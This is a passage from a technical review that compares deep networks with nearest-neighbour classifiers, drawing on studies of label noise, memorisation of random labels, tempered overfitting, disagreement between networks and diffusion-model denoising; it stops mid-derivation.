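
The argument does not apply to 1-NN with a learned distance, because representations can keep changing after fitting, as they do in neural collapse. Kubo and colleagues measured another such change in the later layers, where correctly labelled images of a class, such as frogs, moved apart from mislabelled images of that class as the networks learned the wrong labels.

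A learned distance can change the nearest neighbour even in the two-point example. Suppose that 1-NN measures the distance between two inputs by the difference between their scores instead of by their coordinates. At t = 10, the score of (1, −3) is closer to that of the negative example, but from about t = 19 it is closer to that of the positive one. This version of 1-NN therefore also changes its answer long after training accuracy has reached 100%. The linear classifier changes its answer about 4,100 units of time later, so the two disagree for most of the first 4,120 units.

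Nor does the argument count against a weighted comparison with all stored examples. The two-point classifier is itself a kernel machine, with the dot product as its kernel:

f(x) = w₁(x·x₊) − (w₂/4)(x·x₋),

where x₊ and x₋ are the positive and negative training examples. The kernel is the same throughout training. For the point (1, −3), its value is 1 for the positive example and 12 for the negative one. Only the weights change, and they eventually change enough for the less similar example to determine the answer.

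### A measurement that would separate the explanations

One could study what changes late in training by saving a network when it first fits its training set and again much later, then comparing the labels both copies give to the same held-out inputs. Random batches can make borderline labels switch back and forth, so one would need several late copies to tell lasting changes from this fluctuation. It would also help to continue training a second copy of the early network, updating only its last layer, and to run 1-NN on the representations from the early and late networks.

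| Result | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|
| The loss changes but the labels do not | A change in confidence, which is compatible with a fixed distance |
| The same labels change when only the last layer trains | A moving linear boundary, with no new features |
| Labels change only when earlier layers train, and 1-NN on the new representation changes in the same way | A changing representation, compatible with 1-NN under a learned distance |
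| Labels change, but 1-NN on the new representation does not follow | The network does not follow its nearest neighbours in that representation |

The comparison with 1-NN has to focus on the inputs whose predicted labels changed. If these make up 1% of the held-out set, 1-NN could agree with the network on 99% of all inputs at the later time and still miss every change. Cohen and colleagues tracked agreement with k-NN during training, but only over all test images, so their curves don't show whether k-NN matches the network on the inputs that changed. A test at an earlier layer would also be more informative than one at the last layer, because of neural collapse.

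## How far the effect of a wrong label spreads

Wrong training labels offer another way to compare networks with nearest-neighbour classifiers, without following the predictions over time. Under 1-NN, every new input in the cell of a mislabelled training example gets the same wrong label. A network that has learned a broad rule could ignore the wrong label, or fit it and still classify almost everything around that example correctly.

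Suppose two classes lie so far apart that a new input's nearest neighbours all belong to its own class, and someone flips 30% of the training labels at random. 1-NN copies a single label, so it is right on about 70% of new inputs. k-NN is right whenever more than half of the k neighbours still have their correct labels.

| k | New inputs classified correctly | Wrong training labels reproduced |
|---|---|---|
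| 1 | 70% | 100% |
| 3 | 78% | 51% |
| 5 | 84% | 35% |
| 15 | 95% | 9% |

15-NN limits the effect of wrong labels by outvoting them, so it no longer fits the training set. A network can fit every wrong label and still differ from 1-NN in how far their effect spreads. If the network is right on about 70% of new inputs, the effect has spread as far as it does under 1-NN, whereas 95% would mean it has spread much less.

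### Mislabelled cats

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects, then changed the label of 30% of the training cats to "object". This left 3% of the training set mislabelled. They trained a WideResNet until it matched every training label, including the wrong ones.

On the test images, the network misclassified roughly 30% of the cats as objects but classified the other animals about as well as before. If it had learned a broad rule, it would have called every cat an animal, because that was the best policy when most of the training cats and all the other animals had the label "animal". The errors were also limited to cats, although no label identified which animals were cats.

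1-NN would do the same if its distance measure placed cats near other cats. Pixel distance does not, because the training image closest in pixels usually belongs to another class. The result therefore resembles 1-NN with a learned distance. Nakkiran and Bansal suggest, loosely, viewing such a network as a 1-NN classifier in a space that separates these groups well.

Some networks did not confine their errors to cats in this way. One was a fully connected network, which gets about 40% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images wrong and can't properly tell cats from dogs. Another was a ResNet whose training was stopped early, before it had learned to classify the mislabelled training cats as objects.

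In a harsher experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal changed labels in all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Each image kept its own label with probability 50% or received one of two other labels, chosen for its class, with probabilities 30% and 20%. The correct label was still the most common one in every class, so the noise would not have caused any mistakes in a classifier that always chose the most common label. The trained WideResNet instead predicted labels for each class's test images in nearly the same proportions as in the training data.

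### Feature calibration

Nakkiran and Bansal generalise these results in a conjecture that they call feature calibration. Let L divide the inputs into groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Suppose that a classifier of the same kind, trained on equally many examples with the groups as labels, would put a new input into the wrong group with probability at most ε. The conjecture is that a classifier f which fits its training set then satisfies

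(L(x), f(x)) ≈ (L(x), y),

where y is a label with the same noise as the training labels. The two sides may differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of outcomes. In plain terms, within every group that the classifier could have learned, it predicts each label about as often as that label occurs in the training data.

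They proved this for 1-NN. Let x′ be the training example closest to a new input x. Because 1-NN can learn the groups, x′ belongs to the same group as x with probability at least 1 − ε. If the nearest neighbours of random inputs are distributed like random inputs, the label of x′ is like a label drawn at random from that group, including its wrong labels. 1-NN copies that label, so its predictions have the right proportions. The proof works for any distance measure and any number of dimensions. For networks, the evidence for the conjecture is experimental.

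The formal conjecture is weaker than the cat experiment makes it seem. The WideResNet gets about 4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images wrong, so the tolerance ε is about 0.04 when the groups are the ten classes. A network that called every cat an animal would differ from the training labels by only 0.03 in total variation, which is within that tolerance. The experiment with noise in all ten classes is much better evidence, because a network that ignored that noise would differ by 0.5.

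Matching proportions also don't show that the network mislabels the same cats as 1-NN would. Two classifiers that each label 30% of cats as objects, but choose them independently, would disagree on 42% of cats. One could train a second network on the correct labels, use its representation to find the closest training cat to each test cat, and check whether the first network's mistakes fall mainly on test cats whose neighbour had the wrong label. Nakkiran and Bansal's comparison of proportions does not test this.

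The conjecture fails for k-NN, because voting favours the most common label in a neighbourhood instead of reproducing the proportions. It also fails for ensembles of networks, which vote in a similar way. A single fully fitted network is therefore more like 1-NN than k-NN in this respect. This is compatible with Cohen and colleagues' finding that networks agree with 30-NN on their last representation, because training on wrong labels also changes the representation and can move a mislabelled cat among the objects. The 30 neighbours of a new cat that lands there would then all vote "object".

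### Networks learn common patterns before wrong labels

The network resembles 1-NN only after it has fitted the wrong labels, which usually happens late in training. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Validation accuracy reached its maximum before training accuracy was high, then fell as the networks fitted the random labels.

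A survey, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), attributes the order of learning to how gradients add up. Examples that share a pattern and a label push the parameters in the same direction, while the pushes from wrong labels partly cancel out.

Suppose that a network cannot yet tell 100 cat photographs apart, that 30 of them have the label "dog", and that it gives each a probability p of being a cat. Under the loss −log p for the label "cat" and −log(1 − p) for "dog", the total push on their shared score is

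70(1 − p) − 30p = 70 − 100p.

Training pushes the network towards "cat" until p reaches 0.7. At that point the network correctly classifies all 100 photographs as cats, but its training accuracy is only 70% because 30 are mislabelled. It can reduce the loss further only by using details that distinguish those 30 from the others, and the wrong labels begin to do damage when it does so.

Arpit and colleagues also measured how close the decision boundaries come to ordinary images. They called a validation image critical if they could change its predicted label by altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, too little to see. The share of critical images rose greatly as the networks moved from fitting the real pattern to fitting the noise. So fitting wrong labels also made the boundaries more complicated around images outside the training set.

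Stopping training early can prevent much of this damage. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, trained Wide ResNets to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in photographs of house numbers. When they stopped training at the best moment, the error on correctly labelled test images approached zero as the training set grew, even when many training labels were wrong. The error instead settled at a level roughly proportional to the share of wrong labels when they trained until the networks fitted every label.

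An early-stopped network is more like k-NN with a large k than 1-NN, because it overrules individual training labels. Nakkiran and Bansal tracked a WideResNet as it trained on noisy CIFAR-10 labels and found that it predicted each label in similar proportions on training and test images throughout training. The network therefore began to repeat the wrong labels on new images at about the same time as it learned them on the training images.

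### Training sets with mostly wrong labels

Networks can learn even when wrong labels far outnumber correct ones. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on correctly labelled images and randomly labelled copies of them, then tested the networks on clean data.

| Dataset | Random labels per correct label | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
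| MNIST | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (correct class among the top five) |

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each image appeared eleven times, and on average two of its eleven labels were correct, one of them by chance. If 1-NN found the closest image and picked one of its labels at random, it would be right at most about 18% of the time.

On MNIST, even a vote among all the copies of the closest image would not have reliably identified the correct label. Each image had 101 labels, of which about 11 were correct, while each wrong label occurred about 10 times, give or take 3. Across 1,000 images of the same digit, the correct label is easy to identify because it occurs about 11,000 times and each wrong one about 10,000 times, give or take 95. A network that gets 91% right must therefore combine the labels of many images.

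These results rule out copying a single neighbour, but they don't contradict the cat experiment. Here the same image appeared with conflicting labels, so no network could fit the whole training set, whereas Nakkiran and Bansal's networks fitted theirs. In a control experiment on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues gave the random labels to different digits instead of repeating the same ones, and accuracy was essentially the same. A network could in principle have fitted all of those labels, but good accuracy does not show that it did.

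When the noise was uneven, accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread noise only while the correct label remained slightly more common than any wrong label. More noise also required more data. A network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits to reach 90% accuracy with 10 random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 with 50.

Wrong labels also did more harm when they belonged to images like those in the test set, as one would expect from any method that relies on similarity. On CIFAR-10, adding randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100 reduced accuracy only about half as much as adding mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures. Adding images of random pixels with random labels did not reduce it noticeably.

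Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a related result for noise that is equally likely to produce any wrong label. With K classes, certain networks approach the lowest possible error as the training set grows, if fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. For ten classes, the limit is 90%, and the MNIST experiment with 100 random labels per correct one was just below it, with about 89% of labels wrong. The theorem does not apply to every network that fits its training set, because it assumes that the networks are consistent, which roughly means that they recover the true probability of each label given enough data.

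### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by how their error behaves as a training set with noisy labels grows without limit. The error of a benign method approaches R\*, the lowest possible error. A tempered method settles at a higher error but still does better than guessing, and a catastrophic method ends up doing no better than guessing. In regression, where the task is to predict a number, the error of a catastrophic method grows without bound.

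| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Benign | k-NN with k growing like log n, networks that stop training early |
| Tempered | 1-NN, k-NN with a fixed k, networks that fit every label |
| Catastrophic | a Gaussian kernel machine with no penalty on its weights |

1-NN and fully fitted networks are therefore both tempered, and their errors are also similar in size. For several datasets, Mallinar and colleagues plotted a network's error on correctly labelled test images against the share of wrong training labels. As the training set grew, the curves approached straight lines with a slope of about one, so 20% wrong labels led to an error of about 20%. For two well-separated classes, 1-NN has exactly this slope. Nobody had a theoretical explanation for why networks have it too.

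A slope of one is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks learn a broad rule and store the exceptions separately. If they did this well, fitting a wrong label would hardly affect other inputs and the slope would be close to zero. In one very simple task, the inputs were random points on a sphere and the correct label was always the same. Even there, fully connected networks that fitted every label in a training set with a few wrong ones failed to learn to always give the correct label.

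In regression, by contrast, a very wide ReLU network can spread noise much less than 1-NN does. If the noise in the training values has variance σ², the squared error of 1-NN ends up σ² above the lowest possible error, however many dimensions the inputs have. For the tangent kernel of such a network, with inputs on a d-dimensional sphere, Mallinar and colleagues' formula gives an excess of only about σ²/d, which is a tenth of the 1-NN excess when d is ten. The derivation relies on non-rigorous approximations, but the formula agreed with their experiments with kernels.

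The evidence that fully fitted networks are tempered is experimental and comes from datasets of moderate size. Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether such networks are benign on other tasks. Most proofs of benign overfitting cover a different case, where inputs have very many dimensions. According to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all such work on neural networks requires significantly more dimensions than training examples. Farné and colleagues' kernel machine for rules and facts also relied on high dimension.

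Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, found that adding a constant to a linear classifier's score can raise the number of dimensions needed for benign overfitting, and that the extra conditions are strongest when some labels are wrong. For regression with neural networks, *Deep lifts* (2026) derives an error guarantee that levels off above zero when a constant share of the labels is wrong. This is compatible with tempered overfitting but does not prove it, because the error itself could keep falling after the guarantee stops improving.

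### Fitting a wrong label without spreading it

Some methods reproduce every wrong label and still approach the lowest possible error. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, constructed one by giving the neighbours in k-NN unequal weights. With labels 0 and 1, it computes

η̂(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / ‖x − xᵢ‖^δ,

where the sums run over the k nearest neighbours of x, and answers 1 if η̂(x) is above ½. The exponent δ must be positive and less than half the number of dimensions. As x approaches a training example, that example's weight becomes infinite, so the rule always reproduces its label. A short distance away, the other neighbours outvote it.

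In the plane with one red example at the origin and eight blue ones around it, 1-NN and the weighted rule both fit all nine labels but produce red areas of very different sizes. Under 1-NN, the red cell reaches 1.25 units along each axis. If the weighted rule uses all nine examples with δ = 0.5, the blue examples have a total weight of about 5.35 near the origin. The red one outweighs them only within 0.035 units of the origin, so the red area is about a thousandth of its size under 1-NN.

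For the error to approach its lowest possible value, k has to grow with the training set, but more slowly. The vote then becomes more reliable, as in ordinary k-NN, and the share of new inputs that fall in the areas around wrong labels shrinks towards zero. If the true probabilities vary smoothly and the inputs have ten dimensions, the guaranteed bound on the squared error of η̂ shrinks only like n^(−1/6), so halving the bound takes 64 times as much data.

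Belkin and colleagues also studied a method that connects training examples into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and fills in values linearly between the corners. If one corner has a wrong label in d dimensions, 1-NN gives that label to about 1/d of the shape, while the linear method gives it to only 1/2^d. In ten dimensions, those fractions are about a tenth and a thousandth. The linear method isn't fully benign in a fixed number of dimensions, but its error gets very close to the lowest possible error as the number of dimensions grows.

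These methods predict entirely from stored examples. A network that fitted wrong labels without spreading them would therefore be evidence against copying the nearest example, but not against every kind of comparison with training examples. The slope of one is also limited evidence for 1-NN, since Nakkiran and Bansal saw similar behaviour in decision trees and kernel machines, which predict in other ways.

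Even when a wrong label affects only a tiny area, inputs in that area are still misclassified. Belkin and colleagues proved that if every region contains some label noise, a classifier that fits all its training labels and approaches the lowest possible error will, with enough training data, have misclassified points arbitrarily close to every input. Random new inputs almost never hit these points, but an attacker could search for them. They suggest this as one possible source of adversarial examples in neural networks.

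Mitra wrote in *Fitting Elephants* (2021) that nobody knew whether some class of deep networks could also fit noisy labels and approach the lowest possible error in any number of dimensions. A later theorem by Radhakrishnan and colleagues on infinitely wide and deep networks supplies such a class, since one of their limiting classifiers weights examples in a similar way. The theorem does not cover networks of ordinary size.

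Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, separates the label noise that a learner stores from the noise that affects its predictions on new inputs. Every learner that fits its training set stores all the noise, which is 0.88 bits per example when 30% of the labels are flipped. To measure the effect on a new input, Nikolaou imagines training the learner many times on fresh samples and computes the entropy of its predictions for that input. The entropy is zero if the prediction is always the same. For 1-NN at the same noise level, it is also 0.88 bits, so 1-NN passes on all the noise it stores.

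Nikolaou compared five learners on 4,096 examples with one useful feature and 16 irrelevant bits. 10% or 20% of the labels were wrong, depending on the useful feature. All five learners fitted almost every training label.

| Learner | Entropy of predictions (bits) | Error above the lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table with a majority vote | 0.007 | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5% |
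| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4% |
| 1-NN | 0.642 | 12.5% |
| Decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1% |

The first learner looks up the label of any input in its training data, and otherwise takes a vote among examples with the same useful feature. Nikolaou built it for this task and specified which feature is useful, an advantage the random forest lacks. The forest still limits the effect of wrong labels well because it averages many decision trees, although each tree alone spreads that effect.

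None of the five is a neural network, but Nakkiran and Bansal made a related measurement on networks. They trained pairs of ResNet18s on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the two networks in a pair disagreed about as often as each was wrong. Nikolaou proves that this equality holds for 1-NN when the training set is very large. It fails for methods that approach the lowest possible error on noisy data, because two copies end up giving the same answers. In Nikolaou's example, two 1-NN classifiers disagreed on 30% of inputs and had an error of 27%, while two random forests disagreed on 1.4% and had an error of 15.4%. The ResNets were closer to 1-NN than to the random forests, but they had trained on the ordinary CIFAR labels, so the comparison does not directly measure how far a wrong label spreads.

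## What networks trained on random labels do with new inputs

If every training label is random, the labels contain no pattern to learn, so a network can fit them only by memorising. Its answers on new inputs then come from memorisation alone, which makes random labels a good test of whether a memorising network gives each new input the label of its nearest training example.

### Fitting meaningless labels

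Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on ordinary data and on copies with every label replaced at random, keeping the step sizes and other settings the same. On CIFAR-10, a small version of the convolutional network Inception reached 100% training accuracy with both true and random labels. Without augmentation or weight decay, its test accuracy was 85.8% with true labels and 9.8% with random labels, which is no better than guessing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

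Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random pixels. Training started to make progress sooner on random pixels than on photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because photographs of the same class resemble one another, while random pictures are further apart and so easier to label arbitrarily.

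These results undermined a standard explanation of why networks do well on new data, which was that they can represent only fairly simple patterns. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, a network limited in this way should have failed to fit the random labels, so its error should have been high on the training set too.

Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, makes the problem precise. For two classes, it is

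E_σ [ max_h (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where the σᵢ are random labels of +1 or −1, the maximum is over all classifiers h that the method can produce, and E_σ averages over the random labels. A small value guarantees that training and test accuracy are close. If some network fits almost every random labelling, the value is about 1 and the guarantee says nothing. Another approach, uniform stability, limits how much replacing one training example can change the result. It does not depend on the labels, so it cannot explain why the same training procedure generalises with true labels and not with random ones.

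Weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10, but the small Inception still fitted them. Augmentation and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy on true labels only to 89.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and only 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs with d entries each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 weights. They first pick a direction a that gives each training input a different value of a·x, and sort the inputs by this value. They then add one ReLU unit per input, which switches on just below that input's value. Each unit is inactive on all earlier inputs, so they can choose its weight to fit the current input's label without changing the network's output on the earlier ones. Another direction would give a different network that fits the same labels but can give different answers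 on new inputs.

### True labels in the same network

The experiment shows that these networks can memorise a whole training set, but not that they do so when the labels are true. Feldman showed that the average memorisation score equals training accuracy minus accuracy on new inputs, which allows a rough comparison. If new images also receive random labels, the small Inception predicts 10% of those labels correctly, so its average score is about 0.9. With true labels and no augmentation or weight decay, its average score is about 0.14, so the same network memorises far less when there is a pattern to learn.

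Methods that compare inputs with stored examples can also fit random labels, so this ability does not distinguish networks from them. 1-NN fits any labels, and so does a kernel machine with a Gaussian kernel. Zhang and colleagues fitted such a machine to the raw CIFAR-10 pixels without regularisation, and it classified 54% of the test images correctly. This is well above the 38.6% of 1-NN with the L1 distance, but far below Inception's accuracy.

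### Do memorising networks agree with one another?

A network trained on random labels and a 1-NN classifier would both be right about 10% of the time on new images, so test accuracy cannot show whether the network copies the label of the nearest training image. 1-NN with a fixed distance always gives the same answers from the same training set. So if networks trained on the same random labels all copied neighbours under one common distance, they would agree on new images, even though their answers would be meaningless.

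In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) compared convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 in three conditions, with 20 networks in each. They used the true labels in the first condition, gave each photograph a fixed random label in the second, and replaced the photographs with random pixels in the third. Networks in the same condition had the same training data and settings and differed only in their random starting weights.

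They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), with H(p) = −10 Σₖ pₖ log₁₀ pₖ,

where pₘ lists the probabilities that network m gives to the ten classes, p̄ is the average of these lists and M is the number of networks. H measures uncertainty, from 0 for complete certainty to 10 for equal probabilities. If all 20 networks are completely undecided, both terms are 10 and the JSD is zero. If half are certain of "cat" and half of "dog", the JSD is 3.0. If 20 networks are all certain and each picks a class at random, the JSD averages about 8.9. The measure is therefore high only when networks disagree confidently.

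Networks trained on true labels rarely disagreed with each other on either training or test images. With random labels, the networks disagreed for a while during training and then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. With random pixels, disagreement on new inputs rose to about the level expected from independent random choices.

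With random labels on real photographs, disagreement stayed somewhat below that level. The networks may have shared some weak tendency, but uneven confidence could also explain the gap, because Attri and Guth assume in their reference curve that all 20 networks are equally confident. When they varied the starting weights in further experiments, the label predicted for a test image was evenly spread over the ten classes.

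This is strong evidence against 1-NN with any distance that all the networks share, including pixel distance and any distance that the architecture and training data fully determine. It also counts against a weighted comparison with one shared kernel, although in the fixed-kernel limit each prediction includes an extra term from the untrained network, which depends on the starting weights.

Random labels make the test very sensitive to whether two networks copy the same neighbour. If two networks trained on true labels copy different neighbours for a new photograph of a cat, both neighbours are probably cats, so the networks still agree. With random labels, the neighbours' labels differ 90% of the time, so two networks that find different neighbours for half of all new images would disagree on 45% of all new images. However, many training images can be almost equally close to a new one, and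 a small change in how distance is measured can then change which is closest. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the networks using identical distance measures than against their using similar ones.

### Agreement between networks with ordinary labels

Networks trained on true labels also disagree. Nakkiran and Bansal found that pairs of ResNets trained on separate data did so about as often as each was wrong, and they state this more generally as a conjecture:

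Pr[f₁(x) = y] ≈ Pr[f₁(x) = f₂(x)],

where f₁ and f₂ are two classifiers of the same kind and y is the correct label of a new input x. This does not follow from accuracy alone. If both networks have an error rate of 20%, they could disagree on anything from none of the inputs to 40% of them, but the conjecture predicts about 20%.

1-NN also satisfies this agreement conjecture in some settings. But decision trees and kernel machines do too in Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments, so sharing this property is only weak evidence that networks resemble 1-NN.

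*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found nearly the same equality when both networks had the same training set and differed only in their starting weights or in the order they saw the data. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house-number photographs of SVHN, test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. At a test error of 10%, two networks would therefore disagree on about 8% to 10% of images. Two 1-NN classifiers with the same training set and the same distance would never disagree, so this is evidence against the networks sharing a distance, even when they are trained on ordinary labels.

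Jiang and colleagues explain the equality through calibration. A large group of networks is calibrated if, among the inputs that a share q of the networks assign to a class, a share q belong to that class. Suppose 80% of the networks label certain images "cat" and 20% label them "dog". Two randomly chosen networks agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If 80% of these images are cats and 20% are dogs, a randomly chosen network is also right with probability 0.68.

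The proof does not explain why networks are calibrated. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, so the proof's explanation may fail where there are many errors. Nakkiran and Bansal ruled out a simpler explanation, in which all networks get easy images right and guess at random on hard ones. Their experiments showed no such clean division, and the equality held on average but not image by image.

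### Memorising more examples with fewer presentations each

Attri and Guth found that a network trained on random labels needed to see each example fewer times as the training set grew. That number would have stayed the same if the network stored each label separately, and would have risen if the examples competed for space.

They trained networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 images and recorded the epoch at which training accuracy reached 95%, which is also the number of presentations per image. With a constant batch size and step size, it roughly followed

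t₉₅(n) = a + b/n,

where n is the number of training images. The limit a was 10.3 presentations for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The value of b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. Taking b as 75,000, a network trained on random labels needs about 59 presentations per image with 3,125 images and 36 with 50,000.

A fall is unsurprising for true labels, because each new photograph of a cat helps the network classify other cats, but random labels don't help in this way. The fall also occurred with random pixels, so it doesn't require structure shared by natural photographs.

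However, the formula has a simple interpretation that weakens the evidence against separate storage. Each batch contained 108 images, so b/n epochs amount to b/108 updates, or about 700, whatever the size of the training set. We would expect this pattern if a network first needed about 700 updates to get started and then had to train on each image a fixed number of times. The network could still store the images largely independently after this shared initial phase.

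Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once and offer the formula as a description of five dataset sizes, not as a general law. They also tried increasing the batch size and step size in proportion to the dataset. The number of presentations still fell as the dataset grew for true and random labels, but with random pixels the networks trained on the larger datasets did not finish memorising within 100 epochs. An initial phase of 700 updates cannot explain the continued fall, because the number of updates per epoch was the same for every dataset size, but a phase whose length depends on the number of updates multiplied by the step size could.

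### What random-label training takes from the images

Networks that memorise random labels still learn something about the images themselves. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained networks on random labels and then on different images. One experiment used the convolutional network VGG16, with 20,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images in the first round and 25,000 others in the second. In many settings, the second round was faster than training from scratch, whether its labels were real or random. Larger weights can also speed up training, so the researchers scaled the weights back to their original size before the second round.

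Much of the benefit comes from aligning the first layer's weights with the data's principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. Maennel and colleagues proved that training on random labels produces this alignment on average when the inputs are normally distributed and centred on zero. The proof relies on symmetry. If the inputs vary equally in several directions, and neither the starting weights nor the labels favour any of them, then on average training doesn't either. The weights aligned in approximately the same way when the inputs were small patches of real photographs.

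Maennel and colleagues replaced the trained first-layer filters of a simple convolutional network with new random ones that had the same variances and correlations. This reproduced nearly all of the gain in speed, so the benefit in this network came from general statistics of the images, not from stored details of particular photographs.

In other settings, the second round was slower because the later layers had specialised. Many of their ReLU units stopped responding to the new images, leaving the network with less usable capacity. Widening the network reduced the problem. Random-label training can give networks similar statistics in their early layers, even though Attri and Guth's networks gave different final answers. The alignment is unlikely to explain the roughly 700 initial updates, since b was about the same for random pixels, which have no such preferred directions.

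### Recovering correct answers from inside a memorising network

When only some training labels are random, a classifier that uses a network's inner layers can be more accurate on new inputs than the network itself. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) tested this in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* with a probe, a simple classifier that uses one layer's representation. Using the same partly random labels as the network, the probe finds the main directions in which each class's training examples vary. It then assigns a new input to the class whose directions lie at the smallest angle to the input's representation.

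The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images. With ten classes, redrawing 80% of the labels at random makes about 72% of all labels wrong, because some redrawn labels match the originals by chance.

| Network and data | Network, 40% redrawn | Best probe, 40% redrawn | Network, 80% redrawn | Best probe, 80% redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 73.3% | 96.5% | 32.1% | 83.4% |
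| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 61.4% | 81.9% | 25.6% | 73.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.5% | 62.0% | 20.0% | 43.9% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.5% | 31.4% | 3.4% | 5.0% |

These figures slightly overstate the probe's accuracy, because Ketha and Ramaswamy chose the best layer by test accuracy. They also tried five other probes, including k-NN with k = 5, and got broadly similar accuracies.

These results are compatible with the networks using the similarities in their own representations by copying the label of a single neighbour. Suppose that a new digit's neighbours all belong to its true class and that 28% of the training labels are correct. 1-NN is then right 28% of the time and 5-NN about 42%, while a rule that combines thousands of examples can be right nearly always. The fully connected network's 32.1% is close to the 1-NN figure. The probes may do better only because they combine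 more labels.

For networks trained on entirely random labels, Ketha and Ramaswamy gave the probe the true training labels after the network had finished training. On MNIST, the probe on the last hidden layer reached 95% test accuracy, while the network's own accuracy was at chance. But 1-NN on raw MNIST pixels reaches about 97% with true labels, so the result shows that the network kept the information needed to tell digits apart, not that it learned to recognise them. Probes on untrained networks also did much better than chance, though training usually improved accuracy in at least one layer.

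Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, tracked the probes' accuracy during training. In most networks, it first rose with the network's own accuracy, then fell less than the network's as the network memorised the wrong labels. They also built a linear probe with one direction per class and copied those directions into the network's last layer. In many cases, this improved the network's test accuracy without further training. The main exception was ResNet-18, where the edited network was often worse, especially with fewer random labels.

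Where the edit worked, the last hidden layer still separated the true classes usefully, and much of the loss in accuracy came from how the output layer used that representation. Training pushes a logistic regression probe to fit the wrong labels, and the probe often lost accuracy along with the network. This again suggests that accuracy depends on the classification rule as well as the representation.

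### A distance of its own for each network

Defenders of the nearest-neighbour view can reply that each network learns its own distance. Different starting weights can lead to different representations, and therefore different nearest neighbours. Suppose two 1-NN classifiers store a red example at (1, 0) and a blue one at (0, 2). The first uses ordinary distance, so it labels a new point at the origin red. The second uses a representation that stretches the first coordinate by a factor of three. The red example is then 3 away and the blue one 2, so this classifier labels the point blue. Both classifiers fit the training set and assign their predicted labels with full confidence.

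This reply is compatible with everything Attri and Guth observed, because they compared networks with one another and not with the nearest neighbours in each network's own layers. One could test it by taking a network trained entirely on random labels and finding the training image closest to each test image, as measured in one of the network's layers. If the network copies that neighbour, its prediction should match the neighbour's random label, but if the neighbour is irrelevant, the two should match only about 10% of the time. With true labels, they would often match simply because both were correct.

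Neural collapse could make the network and its neighbours agree almost automatically in the last representation. A match well above 10% at an earlier layer, before the network has sorted the images by their random labels, would be much better evidence. The neighbours found by a separately trained network could serve as a control, and they should predict the first network's answers less well if each network has its own measure of distance. Cohen and colleagues' comparison under random labels does not settle the question, because they used 30 neighbours and the last representation.

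A high match rate could still arise without copying, so a further test is to change the neighbour's label and retrain the network from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. If the network copies that neighbour, its answer on the test image should change to the new label. Retraining after any small change to the data could also alter the answer, so the experiment needs many test images and a control that changes the label of a more distant training image instead.

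## Whether generated images and text come from the closest training examples

Because a generative model produces whole images or texts rather than choosing from a short list of labels, researchers can search the training set for an output to see whether the model copied it. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, they can also calculate what perfect training would produce, which is very close to a nearest-neighbour rule.

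### The perfect solution can only copy

A diffusion model uses a network trained to estimate a training image x from a noisy copy y, made by adding random noise of strength σ to every pixel. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and x, averaged over training images, noise and noise levels. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, lowering the noise level a little each time.

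Suppose that the network could represent any function. A given y could have come from any of the training images, and the probability that it came from image i is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²). The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the images, weighted by these probabilities:

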